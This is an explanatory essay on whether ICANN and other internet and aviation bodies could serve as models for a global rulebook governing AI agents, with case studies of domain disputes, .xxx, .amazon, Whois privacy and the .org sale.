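# Internet and Aviation Governance as a Model for a Global Rulebook for AI Agents

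## What a rulebook for all AI agents would have to do

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that takes actions in other systems on someone's behalf with little supervision. For example, a coding agent edits files and runs tests, and a customer-service agent changes bookings. Much of the appeal is that the user does not have to approve every step. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) write in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that software has to keep going to be called an agent.

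Agents also act on systems that belong to other people, often in other countries, and no organization writes rules that bind all of them. An agent rulebook would aim to bind every AI agent, whoever made or runs it. The internet, telecommunications and radio, and civil aviation already have worldwide technical rules, and the organizations behind those rules have decades of practice at getting companies and governments to follow them. Their record is the best available evidence on what an agent rulebook would need.

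### One booking and the people it touches

Suppose a traveller in Osaka asks an AI agent to book a room in Lisbon, and the agent reserves one on a small hotel's website with the traveller's card. The traveller is the agent's principal, the person or organisation it acts for. The hotel is a non-principal, a party affected by an agent it did not instruct. The hotel never chose to deal with an agent, and its staff may not know that one made the booking.

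Some non-principals are affected less directly. If the agent holds rooms at five hotels while the traveller decides, four of the hotels may turn guests away needlessly, and those guests are non-principals too. Shi and DiFranzo mention a booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel.

Developers already use this vocabulary, though a little differently. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic means its Claude models to behave, the principals are Anthropic itself, the businesses that build products on the model, and the users. The non-principals are other people in the conversation, other AI agents, and inputs such as documents and search results. Because this definition covers only what the model meets while it works, it leaves out the guest who cannot get a room in Lisbon. An agent rulebook would have to take her into account as well.

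### Who sets the rules now

What an agent may do to the hotel depends largely on the agent's developer. Anthropic, for example, wants Claude to be honest and considerate toward the other side in a negotiation without representing that side's interests. This rule benefits non-principals such as the hotel, but the hotel had no part in writing it, cannot enforce it, and loses that benefit when the next agent comes from another developer. Anthropic also warns that Claude may not always behave as the document describes. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) raises a further difficulty: one company may have developed, and may operate, both the agent that sells a product and the agent that negotiates its price.

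The projects that maintain agent protocols, which are shared formats for exchanging data, write a second layer of rules. The most widely used protocol is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to outside tools and data. Anthropic released it in November 2024 and handed it to an industry foundation a year later. No one has to use it. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) attributes the success of such protocols to network effects, in which a format becomes more useful to each adopter as others adopt it. Such protocols mostly settle how an agent asks for a room, not how many rooms it may ask for.

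National law matters too, above all the law of agency, which courts developed for human agents such as brokers. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) stresses that this law covers three parties: the principal, the agent and the third party who deals with the agent. According to *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), when an agent discloses whom it represents and has authority to make the contract, the contract binds the principal and the third party. When the agent hides its principal, the third party may treat the agent as the principal. The law also presumes that agents guarantee that they have authority to act. Without such protections, a principal could keep the good bargains and disown the bad ones, and people would stop dealing with agents.

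The hotel's position is weaker when the agent is software. If the traveller stays hidden, or the agent went beyond its authority, the hotel's ordinary claim is against the agent, but a program has no money and cannot be sued. The hotel must then look for a person or company behind it, perhaps one in California acting for a customer in Japan, and persuade a court to take the case.

### Coordination rules and constraints

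Coordination rules, such as a shared message format, need almost no enforcement because each party wants to follow them once the others do. Suppose a developer and a hotel chain can each build for format X or format Y. If both choose X, the developer gains 2 and the chain gains 1; if both choose Y, the developer gains 1 and the chain gains 2; if they choose differently, no booking goes through and each gets 0. Once the chain has settled on X, the developer would gain nothing by building for Y, so no inspector is needed to make him comply.

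The two may still disagree about which format to use, and the one whose choice wins can gain a lasting advantage. Bucknall and colleagues note that whoever defines a protocol's specification has considerable power over everyone who builds on it, even without formal authority. Better formats also don't always spread. If everyone already uses one format, the first to switch to a better one bears the cost and gains little until others follow. Bucknall and colleagues give this as one reason secure internet protocols have spread slowly.

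A constraint is a rule that forbids a party from doing something that may benefit it. Suppose two developers, A and B, have booking agents that can hold either one room or five while the user decides. Holding five gives the user more choice. But if every agent holds five, hotels start to demand payment in advance, and all users are worse off. The table ranks each developer's outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with A's listed first.

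| | B's agent holds one room | B's agent holds five rooms |
|---|---|---|
| **A's agent holds one room** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A's agent holds five rooms** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds one room, A does better by holding five (4 against 3). If B holds five, A still does better by holding five (2 against 1). The same is true for B, so both hold five and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held one. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise by both developers to hold one room each does not solve it, because each gains by breaking the promise as long as the other keeps it.

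Arthur Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, used this distinction to explain why agreements between states differ so much. He argued that coordination enforces itself and can rest on convention alone. Problems of the second type require what he called collaboration, which needs ways to monitor cheating and secure compliance, and so tends to produce more formal institutions. By his test, an agreement is self-enforcing only if a breach brings an immediate loss that comes from the breach itself and not from other people's response to it. A rule that works because an authority expels offenders fails this test. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *International "Standards" and International Governance*, applied the same distinction to international standards and concluded that the two kinds of problem call for different mixtures of public and private governance.

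A body's success with coordination rules is weak evidence that it can enforce constraints. It may have repeatedly gotten the whole world to use one format and still not know how to stop anyone from doing something profitable.

The table also leaves out the hotel. A and B both gain from restraint only because hotels can respond by demanding payment in advance. If the people harmed have no way to respond, both developers may do best when both hold five rooms, and then neither has a reason to agree to a limit. Stein notes that the situations in his own examples are dilemmas only for particular players, and that everyone else may be glad of the outcome, as the public is when companies fail to fix prices. An agreement among developers therefore does not guarantee that non-principals benefit. A constraint that protects only non-principals needs backing from someone other than the parties it restrains.

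### Four jobs

For a rule of either kind to work, someone has to write it, get it adopted, detect breaches and impose consequences for them.

A rule on message format needs little separate enforcement, because the hotel's system rejects any request in the wrong format, which both reveals the breach and punishes it. A limit on room holds is harder at every stage. Its writers must define a hold and say how long one may last. Developers who lose by the rule must then adopt it, including those who never came to the meeting.

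Each hotel sees only its own booking, so someone would have to pool the hotels' records or inspect the agent's to learn that one agent had reserved five rooms. Outsiders can currently see little of this information. Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 public research papers and documents about agents. Of these, 40 clearly described the agent's use of tools and 37 the monitoring of its actions, but only six clearly described the points at which someone could step in and stop the agent, and only one described a way to contest what it had done. Companies may have better controls than they publish, but a hotel can't use a procedure it has never heard of. Shi and DiFranzo think an affected outsider needs only to know which action concerned them, what authority was claimed for it and which organisation is responsible, and to have a way to get it corrected.

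A rulebook can deter breaches through fines, lawsuits or the loss of customers. Bodies without police or courts often rely on a control point, something every participant needs and its holder can withhold from those who break a rule. One control point on the internet is the root zone, the master list of top-level domains (.com, .org, .fr) used to look up every domain name. Whether AI agents depend on anything comparable is one of the main disputes.

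### Who does the writing

International rule-making comes in two broad forms. In multilateral rule-making, only governments decide, usually through national delegations and treaties. In multistakeholder rule-making, companies, engineers, civil society and governments all take part directly.

The word "multistakeholder" is newer than the practice it describes. In a speech published by the Internet Governance Project (2024), the internet governance scholar Milton Mueller says nobody used it when engineers set up the internet's standards body and address registries, or when the organisation that runs domain names was founded. People used the word "privatization" instead. Engineers who wrote internet standards represented only themselves, and their ideas were supposed to be judged on merit.

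The new label came into use between 2002 and 2005, during the World Summit on the Information Society, a United Nations process where many governments objected that a private American corporation was making public policy for the internet. Internet organisations needed a defence that diplomats would recognise. As far as Mueller can tell, they took the term from UN summits of the 1990s, which had let civil society take part. That account fits a note in Abbott and Snidal (2010), *International regulation without international government*, which describes how the UN's 1992 conference on environment and development called for engagement with "major groups" that included business, campaigning organisations and trade unions.

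Mueller wants to retire the word "multistakeholder" because, he argues, any organisation can invite a crowd and claim the label, which hides who decides and how. He openly favours governance without states and would prefer to call it that, but his objection holds for people who do not share his politics. A body where governments only advise and one where they can block a decision may both call themselves multistakeholder, and the difference would matter to a company planning to ignore the rules.

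The two forms can also be combined. Abbott and Snidal describe "orchestration", in which intergovernmental organisations support and steer private bodies instead of negotiating another treaty. A rulebook for AI agents could start with either intergovernmental organisations or private bodies.

### Four bodies, four questions

Four organisations cover most of this range:

- ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, is a California nonprofit that coordinates domain names worldwide and exercises its authority through private contracts.
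- The IETF, the Internet Engineering Task Force, is an open community of engineers that writes most of the internet's protocols and gives governments no formal role.
- The ITU, the International Telecommunication Union, is a United Nations agency in which governments agree rules for telecommunications and radio.
- ICAO, the International Civil Aviation Organization, is the UN agency that writes technical standards for international flight under the 1944 Chicago Convention.

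The same four questions apply to each of them: who may write the rule, whom it binds, what makes them follow it, and how a state can refuse it. An engineer can propose a rule at the IETF, but only states can make ITU treaties. A contract binds the company that signed it and a treaty binds the state that ratified it, while a published protocol binds nobody until people build on it. Compliance may depend on self-interest, a control point, inspection or law.

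The last of these is easy to overlook when the subject is technical. Every company that makes or runs an agent is in some state's territory, and so is the hotel in Lisbon. A government that dislikes a rule may vote against it, give formal notice that it will depart from it, pass a contrary law, or put pressure on the companies within its reach. Some of these actions leave the rule in force for everyone else, while others cause it to collapse.

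## How ICANN makes and enforces rules for domain names

ICANN has no treaty behind it and, under its *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2022), holds no "governmentally authorized regulatory authority". Yet companies worldwide follow its rules, including some that they or their customers would profit from breaking. ICANN's power comes from its control of one list and from the contracts it attaches to that list.

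### One list of top-level domains

Computers find each other by numeric addresses, and the domain name system translates names into those addresses. Suppose an AI agent opens the Lisbon hotel's website at a .com address. The request goes first to a resolver, a server that looks up names and often belongs to the user's internet provider. The resolver queries a root server for the location of the .com servers, and the root server answers from its copy of the root zone. The resolver then queries the .com servers, which direct it to the hotel's own name servers, and those supply the numeric address. Resolvers store answers for a while, so they can skip most of these steps on later visits.

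The root zone has only about 1,400 entries, but the whole domain name system depends on it. If ICANN removed a top-level domain, every name under it would stop working as the answers stored on other servers expired.

No law requires resolver operators to use this list. Anyone can publish a rival root zone, and several groups have done so. But an operator that switched would leave its customers unable to reach some addresses or send them to different sites from everyone else, so nearly all operators stay with the list that the others use. The single root is therefore a coordination rule. Because a top-level domain is worth very little off the list, ICANN can attach conditions to a place on it, and some of those conditions are constraints.

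ICANN has much less control over country-code domains such as Portugal's .pt. National managers run these domains and set most of their own rules, and many have never signed a contract like the ones ICANN requires for .com and .org.

### The chain of contracts

ICANN signs a registry agreement with the company that runs each generic top-level domain, meaning one that does not belong to a country. Verisign, for example, runs .com. ICANN also accredits registrars, the companies that sell names to the public and sign registration agreements with their customers. The hotel's owner has a contract only with the registrar and may never have heard of ICANN.

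ICANN's terms still apply to the domain owner. A registry must sell through accredited registrars, and a registrar must include certain clauses in its customers' agreements. Anyone who wants a name has to accept those clauses. A registry that breaks its agreement can lose its top-level domain, and a registrar that does so can lose its right to sell names, so ICANN seldom needs a court to enforce its rules.

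The companies' agreements also commit them to follow policies that ICANN adopts later, provided that these fall within a list of permitted topics. Each such policy binds every registry and registrar that has signed, including those that argued against it, and no contract has to be renegotiated.

ICANN's Bylaws also limit what these contracts can be used for. ICANN may not regulate the services that use domain names, or the content of those services, beyond its task of coordinating the names. It can make a rule about who may hold the hotel's domain name, but not about how many rooms an AI agent may reserve on the hotel's site.

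### A trademark complaint, from filing to transfer

The best-known constraint in these contracts protects trademark owners from cybersquatters, people who register names built on someone else's trademark to sell or exploit them. In the 1990s, an owner might have had to sue in a foreign court to recover such a name. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, says it designed an alternative at the request of the US government and with the support of its member states. It published its final report in April 1999, and ICANN had the resulting policy in force by October, according to CircleID's *Emergence and consolidation of a jurisprudence of domain names* (2018).

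ICANN's *Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy* (UDRP, 1999) is part of every registration agreement in the generic domains. Anyone who buys a .com name agrees in advance to defend it before a private panel if a trademark owner complains. The trademark owner doesn't need a contract with anyone involved in the registration. In an agent rulebook, a clause in the contract between an agent's user and its provider could similarly give a remedy to non-principals, who are outside that contract.

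On 12 December 2025, Anthropic filed a complaint with WIPO about the domain name anthropicsearch.com. WIPO's *Anthropic, PBC v. Host Master, Njalla Okta LLC* lists Tucows as the registrar and a company in Saint Kitts and Nevis as the holder. An American company could bring a case against a Caribbean one through an office in Geneva, without persuading a court in either country to hear it.

To win, a complainant has to prove three things:

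- The name is identical or confusingly similar to its trademark.
- The holder has no rights or legitimate interests in the name.
- The holder registered the name, and is using it, in bad faith.

Registering a name mainly to sell it to the trademark's owner at a profit counts as bad faith, and so does imitating the trademark to attract visitors for commercial gain. The holder can answer that it already ran a genuine business under the name, that people commonly know it by that name, or that it makes fair and noncommercial use of it. When a name adds "search" to a company's trademark, it is fairly easy to prove that the two are confusingly similar, and the argument is mostly about what the holder has done with the name.

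The complainant normally pays for the case. WIPO charges $1,500 for one panelist and $4,000 for three in a case covering up to five names. If only the holder asks for three panelists, the two sides split the fee. Since March 2026, WIPO (2026) has also offered a one-month service for $4,000.

WIPO then asks the registrar who holds the name, because many holders register through a privacy service that hides their identity. The registrar also locks the name so that the holder can't move it. In the Anthropic case, WIPO wrote to Tucows on Monday, 15 December, one working day after the filing. In a dispute that WIPO (2026) decided, the complainant filed an amended complaint on the day it received the holder's details from the registrar. Other complainants discover that the holder is one of their own licensees, or an honest business with the same name in another country, and withdraw. If they withdraw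 before WIPO formally notifies the holder, WIPO keeps only $100 of the fee.

The holder has 20 days to respond before the panel decides. The panel can only order the registrar to transfer or cancel the name. The registrar waits ten business days after learning of the decision. If the holder sues the complainant in that time, the registrar leaves the name unchanged until the court case ends. Otherwise it carries out the decision. DomainGang's *WhatsApp.ai* describes a complaint filed in July 2025 that led a panel to order the transfer of whatsapp.ai to WhatsApp. ICANN's contracts did not require the procedure for .ai, which belongs to Anguilla, but many country-code managers have adopted it by choice.

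Trademark owners use the system heavily. WIPO handled a record 6,282 domain disputes in 2025, only slightly more than the 6,192 in 2023, according to Domain Name Wire's *WIPO handles record number of domain disputes in 2025* (2026). These figures include cases under similar country-code policies. Four other approved providers also take complaints, and together they issued about 44 percent of the UDRP decisions published in 2025, according to GigaLaw's *Domain Name Disputes Rise and Fall in 2025*.

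Complainants nearly always win. GigaLaw's *2025 Q2 Domain Dispute Digest* (2025) shows that 94.2 percent of outcomes in the second quarter of 2025 were transfers and about 5 percent were denials. The win rate alone does not prove bias, since trademark owners decide which cases are worth bringing. But they also choose the provider, which gives every provider a reason to please them.

The penalties are small. A squatter who loses gives up the name but pays no damages, and a trademark owner who abuses the procedure loses little more than the fee. DomainGang's *DrivenData.com complaint backfires with Reverse Domain Name Hijacking finding* describes a company that filed a complaint against a man who had owned his domain name since 2000. The panel ruled that the company had filed in bad faith, and said it would have made the company pay his legal costs if the rules had allowed it. The procedure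 is probably better at recovering names than at discouraging squatters, and WIPO's caseload of more than 6,000 a year is no evidence that squatting is dying out.

The policy also protects only trademark owners, so a traveller who pays for a room on a fake copy of a hotel's website cannot file a complaint.

### Who writes the policies

Three supporting organisations develop policy at ICANN, one each for generic domain names, country-code domain names and internet addresses. Advisory committees represent governments, ordinary users and technical experts.

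A policy on generic names usually starts with a report by ICANN's staff on the problem. The council of the Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO) then votes on whether to open a policy process. If it does, a working group, usually open to anyone who volunteers, drafts recommendations, publishes them for comment, revises them, and records how much its members agree on each one. The council votes on the recommendations before they go to ICANN's board. Registries and registrars, the companies that a policy would bind, hold one of the council's two voting houses, so they have a large say in whether it passes. The trademark lawyers, businesses and noncommercial groups that sit in the other house also have a large say.

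The board votes last, but when a supermajority of the council supports a recommendation, the board must adopt it unless more than two-thirds of the voting directors (at least 11 of 16) find that it would harm ICANN or its community.

Governments take part through the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC), which advises the board but cannot make policy itself. According to Digital Watch's *GAC discussions on issues related to ICANN accountability and new ICANN bylaws*, the board has to take any GAC advice into account and give reasons if it acts differently. To reject advice that the GAC reached by full consensus, the board needs at least 60 percent of its votes and must then look for a solution that both sides accept.

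ICANN's *Annex 11* (2016), the recommendation that led to the rule, defines full consensus as general agreement with no formal objection. A single government's formal objection can therefore keep advice from reaching the stronger level. The recommendation also says that it creates no new duty for the board to carry out GAC advice.

Sixty percent of 16 directors is 9.6, so the board needs ten votes, one more than the simple majority it needed before the change. The two sides fought over this rule for years. ICANN's *Proposed Bylaws Amendments* (2014) would have required two-thirds, or 11 votes. Its opponents included DotConnectAfrica, a company then in a dispute with ICANN over the domain .africa. Most of the GAC's influence must come from something other than the voting threshold. Directors know that governments can pass laws, and a long public quarrel with them is unpleasant even when the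 board has the votes.

### The end of the American contract

The US government had ICANN set up in 1998 to privatize the domain name system. Its first bylaws, *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (1998), took effect on 6 November. Critics immediately complained that ICANN was secretive and that its leadership did not reflect the internet's global reach. InternetNews' *ICANN Passes New Bylaws to Answer Critics* reported that ICANN responded by planning a membership that would elect directors, with ordinary users choosing some of them. Users elected five directors in 2000, and ICANN then abandoned the elections.

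The US Commerce Department oversaw the root zone for much longer. ICANN managed the zone under a contract with the department, which checked each change before it took effect and could have given the contract to another organisation. In 2014 the department announced that it would give up this role, on the condition that no government or intergovernmental body replaced it. The contract expired on 1 October 2016.

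With the contract gone, no outsider could threaten to take the root zone away from ICANN, so the people who negotiated the handover created the Empowered Community to replace that threat. Its five members are the three supporting organisations, the GAC, and the At-Large Advisory Committee, which represents individual internet users. ICANN's *Empowered Community Approval Action Community Forum* (2026) describes it as a mechanism by which these groups can organise under California law and enforce their powers in court. They can remove individual directors or the whole board, reject budgets and bylaw changes, and bring a case against ICANN before an independent panel. Amendments to the most important bylaws need their approval.

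The community has used these powers mildly. According to Domain Incite's *Community revolts over ICANN’s auction proceeds power grab*, its only real work since 2016 had been to approve appointments to the board and "rubber-stamp the budget". In July 2026 it approved changes to the bylaws on how ICANN's management of the root is monitored and reviewed. The notice from the Empowered Community Administration (2026) lists four members in favour, not including the GAC. The community has never removed the board, perhaps because the threat of removal works, or because groups with such different interests would struggle to agree on it.

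The handover may be hard to repeat for AI. *Does the Multistakeholder Model Work?* (Mok, 2026) credits the handover to timing. When the arrangements took shape, most governments knew almost nothing about the internet, today's big technology companies were small or did not exist, and the US government was willing to give up its position. Governments now treat AI as a matter of industrial competition and national security. Charles Mok, who once chaired ICANN's organisation of users in the Asia-Pacific region, still thinks regulators could borrow some multistakeholder practices.

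### What has worked, and how slowly

ICANN's main achievement is the single root, one list of top-level domains that companies, states and engineers use even though they disagree about most other things. The list did not split when the US government gave up its oversight.

ICANN's ordinary income comes from fees that its contracts impose on registries and registrars, so no government can cut off its funding by withholding a contribution. ICANN also charges for applications for new domains. The 2026 application fee is $227,000, and more than 1,600 applications came in before the window closed on 12 August, as Murphy (2026) reported in *Latest news of the domain name industry*. At the full fee, these would bring in over $360 million, although some applicants qualify for support. Because ICANN depends on fees from the industry, it has a reason to favor growth in the market it oversees.

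New top-level domains also show how long ICANN takes to change its rules. The 2012 application round drew nearly 2,000 applications and added more than 1,200 domains to the root, according to CircleID's *ICANN Opens New gTLD Applications for First Time Since 2012*. ICANN intended to hold further rounds, and a GNSO working group began on the rules for the next one in 2016. The group delivered its final report in 2021, the board adopted most of the recommendations in 2023, and ICANN published the applicant guidebook in December 2025. The next round opened on 30 April 2026, 14 years after the previous one, even though ICANN only had to revise an existing program.

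ICANN moved faster on its trademark policy, which started in October 1999, about six months after WIPO's report. But WIPO had already done the international consultation, the US government wanted the policy, and ICANN was too new to have many procedures. The policy's three-part test has not changed since, and WIPO still describes ICANN's review of the policy as planned and "long-anticipated".

### When ICANN breaks its own rules

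Any person or group that has suffered direct harm from ICANN's alleged breach of its own Bylaws can ask for an independent review. Each side picks one panelist, those two pick a third, and the panel decides whether the board, an officer or the staff broke the rules. The process is supposed to produce binding decisions that courts can enforce. On matters involving the directors' legal duties to ICANN, the panel may not replace the board's reasonable judgment with its own.

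Sophia Bekele, the founder of DotConnectAfrica, argues in CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory* (2026) that the independent review process (IRP) fails even the people who win. Applicants and others have brought more than a dozen reviews since the 2012 round, and she puts the legal cost of filing one in the millions of dollars. Her company applied for .africa and won its review but did not get the domain. When it sued, the court refused to hear the evidence because DotConnectAfrica had argued during the review that it had no other forum. The doctrine of judicial estoppel stops a party from taking one position to win a case and the opposite position in a later one.

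Bekele lists other cases with the same pattern. An applicant for .inc, .llc and .llp won its review and ICANN had to pay $235,000 in fees, but the applicant did not get the domains. The registrar Namecheap won its claim that ICANN had not been transparent, but the contracts it had complained about did not change. A case over .persiangulf ended in January 2026, after eleven years, because the company that brought it had not existed since 2018.

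The panels' rulings support her account of the results but suggest a cause other than the misconduct she alleges. In July 2015 the panel in *DotConnectAfrica Trust v. ICANN* found that the board had acted inconsistently with ICANN's Bylaws, and recommended that ICANN let the company's application for .africa continue through evaluation. ICANN did so, but the application failed because it lacked the required support from African governments, and .africa went to a South African registry that the African Union backed. In the case over .inc, .llc and .llp, the panel's majority faulted the board for not checking an evaluator's work properly and declined to decide whether the applicant deserved priority. Winning a review sent the question back to ICANN but did not settle who should get the domain.

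This limit makes sense because it protects the role of the working groups. If three arbitrators could award domains or rewrite contracts, anyone who lost an argument in a working group could try again before a panel. Courts that review government agencies often observe the same limit, cancelling an unlawful decision and leaving the agency to make a new one. Bekele also wants a forum that can examine staff conduct as well as board decisions. The current Bylaws, which date from the 2016 handover, after the .africa ruling, already cover staff. But Namecheap brought its case in 2020, under these newer rules, so winning still does not guarantee a remedy.

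Mok replied under Bekele's article that her examples were "no doubt true". He denied ever recommending ICANN as a model for AI governance, and Bekele answered with a 2024 post in which he had called it a potential model. Mok's modest defence of ICANN is that it included civil society from the beginning, whereas AI governance has not.

Her list is weaker evidence about the system as a whole than she claims, since she chose the cases and was a party to one of them. But it does show a large difference in cost. A trademark owner can win a name from a squatter within a few months for a $1,500 fee. A company that brings a complaint against ICANN itself may spend millions, by Bekele's estimate, and receive a finding that ICANN should have followed its own rules.

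## Where governments overruled ICANN, and where they could not

Any government can argue against an ICANN decision in the GAC. A few can also give orders, because ICANN or a company under contract to it operates on their territory. Five disputes between 2004 and 2022 show that these orders are much more effective than arguments.

### .xxx and the US Commerce Department

In 2004 ICM Registry applied to run .xxx, a top-level domain for pornography sites. ICANN was then accepting "sponsored" domains, each meant for a clearly defined community that broadly supported the domain. Outside evaluators thought ICM failed this test, because nobody could say precisely which sites belonged to the community. The evaluators had passed only two of the ten applications, so ICANN's board decided to judge the rest itself. On 1 June 2005 it voted 6 to 3, with two abstentions, to negotiate a contract with ICM.

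Governments could have objected earlier. In April the GAC's chairman had written to ICANN that no member had expressed specific reservations about any application in that round. The panel that later reviewed the case described what happened next in its declaration, which ICANN (2016) filed as evidence in another dispute.

On 11 August 2005, five days before the board was due to vote on the .xxx contract, Michael Gallagher, an assistant secretary at the US Commerce Department, wrote to ICANN's chairman, Vint Cerf. He said the department had received nearly 6,000 letters and emails opposing the domain, which was meant for adult material, and asked the board to allow more time for these concerns. He did not ask for a refusal, but his department had to approve every change to the root zone, and the panel found signs that department officials were prepared to keep the domain out. The same officials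 had earlier seemed to favor .xxx. The panel attributed the reversal to a campaign by groups such as the Family Research Council and Focus on the Family, which included thousands of identical emails.

Other governments, including Australia and Sweden, also raised objections. The board put off its vote, turned down a revised contract in May 2006, and on 30 March 2007 rejected the application by 9 votes to 5. It now held that ICM failed the community test and that the contract could force ICANN to supervise what websites published. Susan Crawford, who dissented, called the resolution "unprincipled" and said ICANN should "resist efforts by governments to veto what it does".

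ICM then brought the first case under ICANN's independent review process and won by 2 to 1 in February 2010. The majority found that the board had already accepted in June 2005 that ICM met the community test, and that reopening the question was inconsistent with neutral, documented policy. It called the governments' views "undoubtedly very influential" but was not sure that they had decided the outcome, noting that a board that had simply given in would have refused much sooner. The dissenting judge thought ICM had never met the test.

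The ruling was only advisory, but ICANN accepted its main findings in June 2010 (ICANN, 2010), after a consultation that drew more than 13,700 comments. The board approved the contract on 18 March 2011 and acknowledged that it was departing from some of the GAC's advice (ICANN, *Rationale for Approving Registry Agreement with ICM's for .XXX sTLD*, 2011). ICANN and ICM signed the contract on 31 March (ICANN, *Approval of ICM Registry Application for .XXX*, 2011).

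The Commerce Department could still have kept .xxx out of the root zone, but it let the domain in. Lawrence Strickling, who by then held Gallagher's old post, took a different view of his powers. Domain Incite's *US says it will not block the new gTLD program* reports that, when discussing ICANN's wider program of new domains, he refused to overturn ICANN's decisions because that would give "ammunition" to governments that wanted to act alone. In *Testimony of Assistant Secretary Strickling*, he told a Senate committee that the department's job in the root zone was "clerical" and left it no discretion. American pressure had delayed .xxx by more than five years but had not stopped it.

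### .amazon and the governments of the Amazon basin

The retailer Amazon applied in 2012 for .amazon and its Chinese and Japanese equivalents. Brazil and Peru objected that the name belonged to the region and its people. ICANN's application rules protected certain listed place names, but "amazon" was not among them, so the governments needed another way to stop the applications.

Governments opposed the .AMAZON applications through ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC). Under the rules of that round, consensus advice from the GAC against an application created a strong presumption that the board should refuse it. The United States blocked a consensus until July 2013, when it announced it would stay neutral, and the committee then advised against all three domains. The board accepted the advice on 14 May 2014, according to CircleID's *ICANN to Reconsider the .AMAZON Domain Applications*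 (2017).

Amazon asked for an independent review and won in July 2017, with one of the three panelists partly dissenting, according to the International Centre for Dispute Resolution's *Final Declaration* (2017). The panel's central finding, quoted in Domain Mondo's *New gTLD .AMAZON IRP Final Declaration, What Happens Next?* (2017), was that the board had given "complete deference" to the GAC on whether there was a well-founded public policy reason for refusal. GAC advice could not replace the board's own reasoned decision, according to the passages in Domaining Africa's *Amazon beats ICANN on .amazon gTLD*. The panel also criticised the GAC for advising against the application without letting Amazon submit any information, as Digital Watch's *ICANN advised to re-evaluate the application for .amazon* reports. Domain Incite's *Governments slammed for overreach as Amazon wins gTLD appeal*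 read the ruling as a finding that the board had relied only on groundless objections from a few South American governments.

The panel could only recommend that the board reconsider the applications. The board spent nearly two years encouraging a settlement between Amazon and the eight states of the Amazon Cooperation Treaty Organization. When the talks failed, it accepted Amazon's own proposal in May 2019, in which the company promised to set aside names of cultural importance to the region. The board rejected Colombia's request to reconsider that decision. The governments had won a delay and some concessions, but the domains entered the root zone in 2020, eight years after Amazon applied.

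The people whose name was at stake had no part in this. In Best Bits' *We, the people in the Amazon, would like you to stop talking*, people from the region complained that many parties claimed to speak for their benefit and that nobody had asked what they thought. Non-principals without their own organization at ICANN are heard there mainly through government advice, which in this case did not convey the views of people in the region.

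### Registration data and European privacy law

ICANN's contracts used to require registrars to list, in a public directory called Whois, the name, postal address, email address and telephone number of everyone who held a generic domain name, along with the details of an administrative and a technical contact. Police, trademark lawyers, security researchers and spammers relied on the directory. For about fifteen years, European data protection officials told ICANN that publishing all of this was probably unlawful, but ICANN kept the requirement.

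The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018, with fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher. A registrar with European customers would have had to break either the law or its contract with ICANN. In November 2017, ICANN announced that it would hold off punishing companies that departed from the contract's Whois terms, as long as they explained what they were doing. On 17 May 2018, its board adopted a Temporary Specification that kept the duty to collect the data but let registrars hide most personal details from the public. The board may impose such terms for up to a year without the usual policy process.

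One registrar, a Bonn company called EPAG that was owned by Tucows, went further. It told ICANN that it would stop collecting the administrative and technical contacts, because the GDPR forbids companies to collect more personal data than they need. ICANN sued in the regional court in Bonn on the day the regulation took effect and lost four days later. The judges reasoned that registrants had always been able to list themselves as both contacts, so the extra data could not be essential. They added that ICANN could enforce its contract with EPAG only as far as the contract was consistent with the law. ICANN appealed, and in August the higher regional court in Cologne also refused an injunction, mainly because ICANN had not shown that waiting for a full trial would cause it lasting harm.

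The courts ruled only on emergency applications, so none finally decided whether the contract terms were lawful. EPAG's position still prevailed when ICANN's community wrote a permanent policy that dropped the administrative contact and made the technical one optional. That policy took effect in August 2025, more than seven years after the temporary one. The European Union had never asked ICANN to change the policy through the GAC's consensus procedure. It didn't need to, because the law applied to the registrars and ICANN could not penalize them for disobeying its rules.

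The European Union later legislated in the other direction with its NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, adopted in December 2022. The directive requires member states to make registries and registrars keep accurate and complete registration data, verify it, and answer justified requests for it within 72 hours. Companies outside the EU that offer these services there must appoint a representative in a member state. The required data include the contact details of whoever administers the domain, if that person is not the holder, so European law now requires a version of the information that a German court would not let ICANN require by contract. This is compatible with the GDPR, which lets companies collect data that another law requires but does not give a private contract the same effect.

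### The sale of .org

Public Interest Registry (PIR), a nonprofit incorporated in Pennsylvania, runs .org. Its parent is the Internet Society, another nonprofit, which also gives the IETF its legal home. In November 2019 the Internet Society agreed to sell PIR for about $1 billion to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm. Under the deal, PIR would become a for-profit company and take on a $360 million loan. Many of the charities and campaign groups with .org addresses protested, but they had no contractual right to stop the sale.

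PIR's contract required it to get ICANN's approval for a change of control, and ICANN could not unreasonably withhold that approval. ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020) describes three rounds of questions to PIR, five extensions of the deadline and around 30 briefings for the board. By mid-April 2020 the board had still not decided.

California's attorney general, who supervises charities registered in the state, including ICANN, then intervened. He had subpoenaed ICANN in January for information about the sale, and on 15 April he wrote to its board. In that letter, *Proposed Ethos Capital Takeover of .ORG Registry Agreement*, Becerra (2020) cited his legal power to make charities follow their articles of incorporation, quoted ICANN's commitment to the "global public interest", and concluded that ICANN "must exercise its authority to withhold approval". He worried that PIR could not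 service the loan, that Ethos had no record of running a registry, and that the Internet Society had not sought competing bids. He promised "whatever action necessary" to protect Californians and nonprofits.

The board had planned to decide that Friday, but Domain Name Wire reported that the board dropped the item and agreed with Ethos and PIR to move the deadline to 4 May. On 30 April it rejected the sale, objecting to the debt and to how little it knew about the investors. PIR had offered to limit its prices until 2027 and to create a council that could veto changes to its rules on censorship and user data. However, PIR's own board would have approved the council's members, and ICANN would have had to enforce the promises. Andrew Sullivan, the Internet Society's chief executive, complained that ICANN had taken too long and had overreached, according to CircleID's *ICANN Board Rejects the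 Proposed Sale of .ORG to Ethos Capital* (2020).

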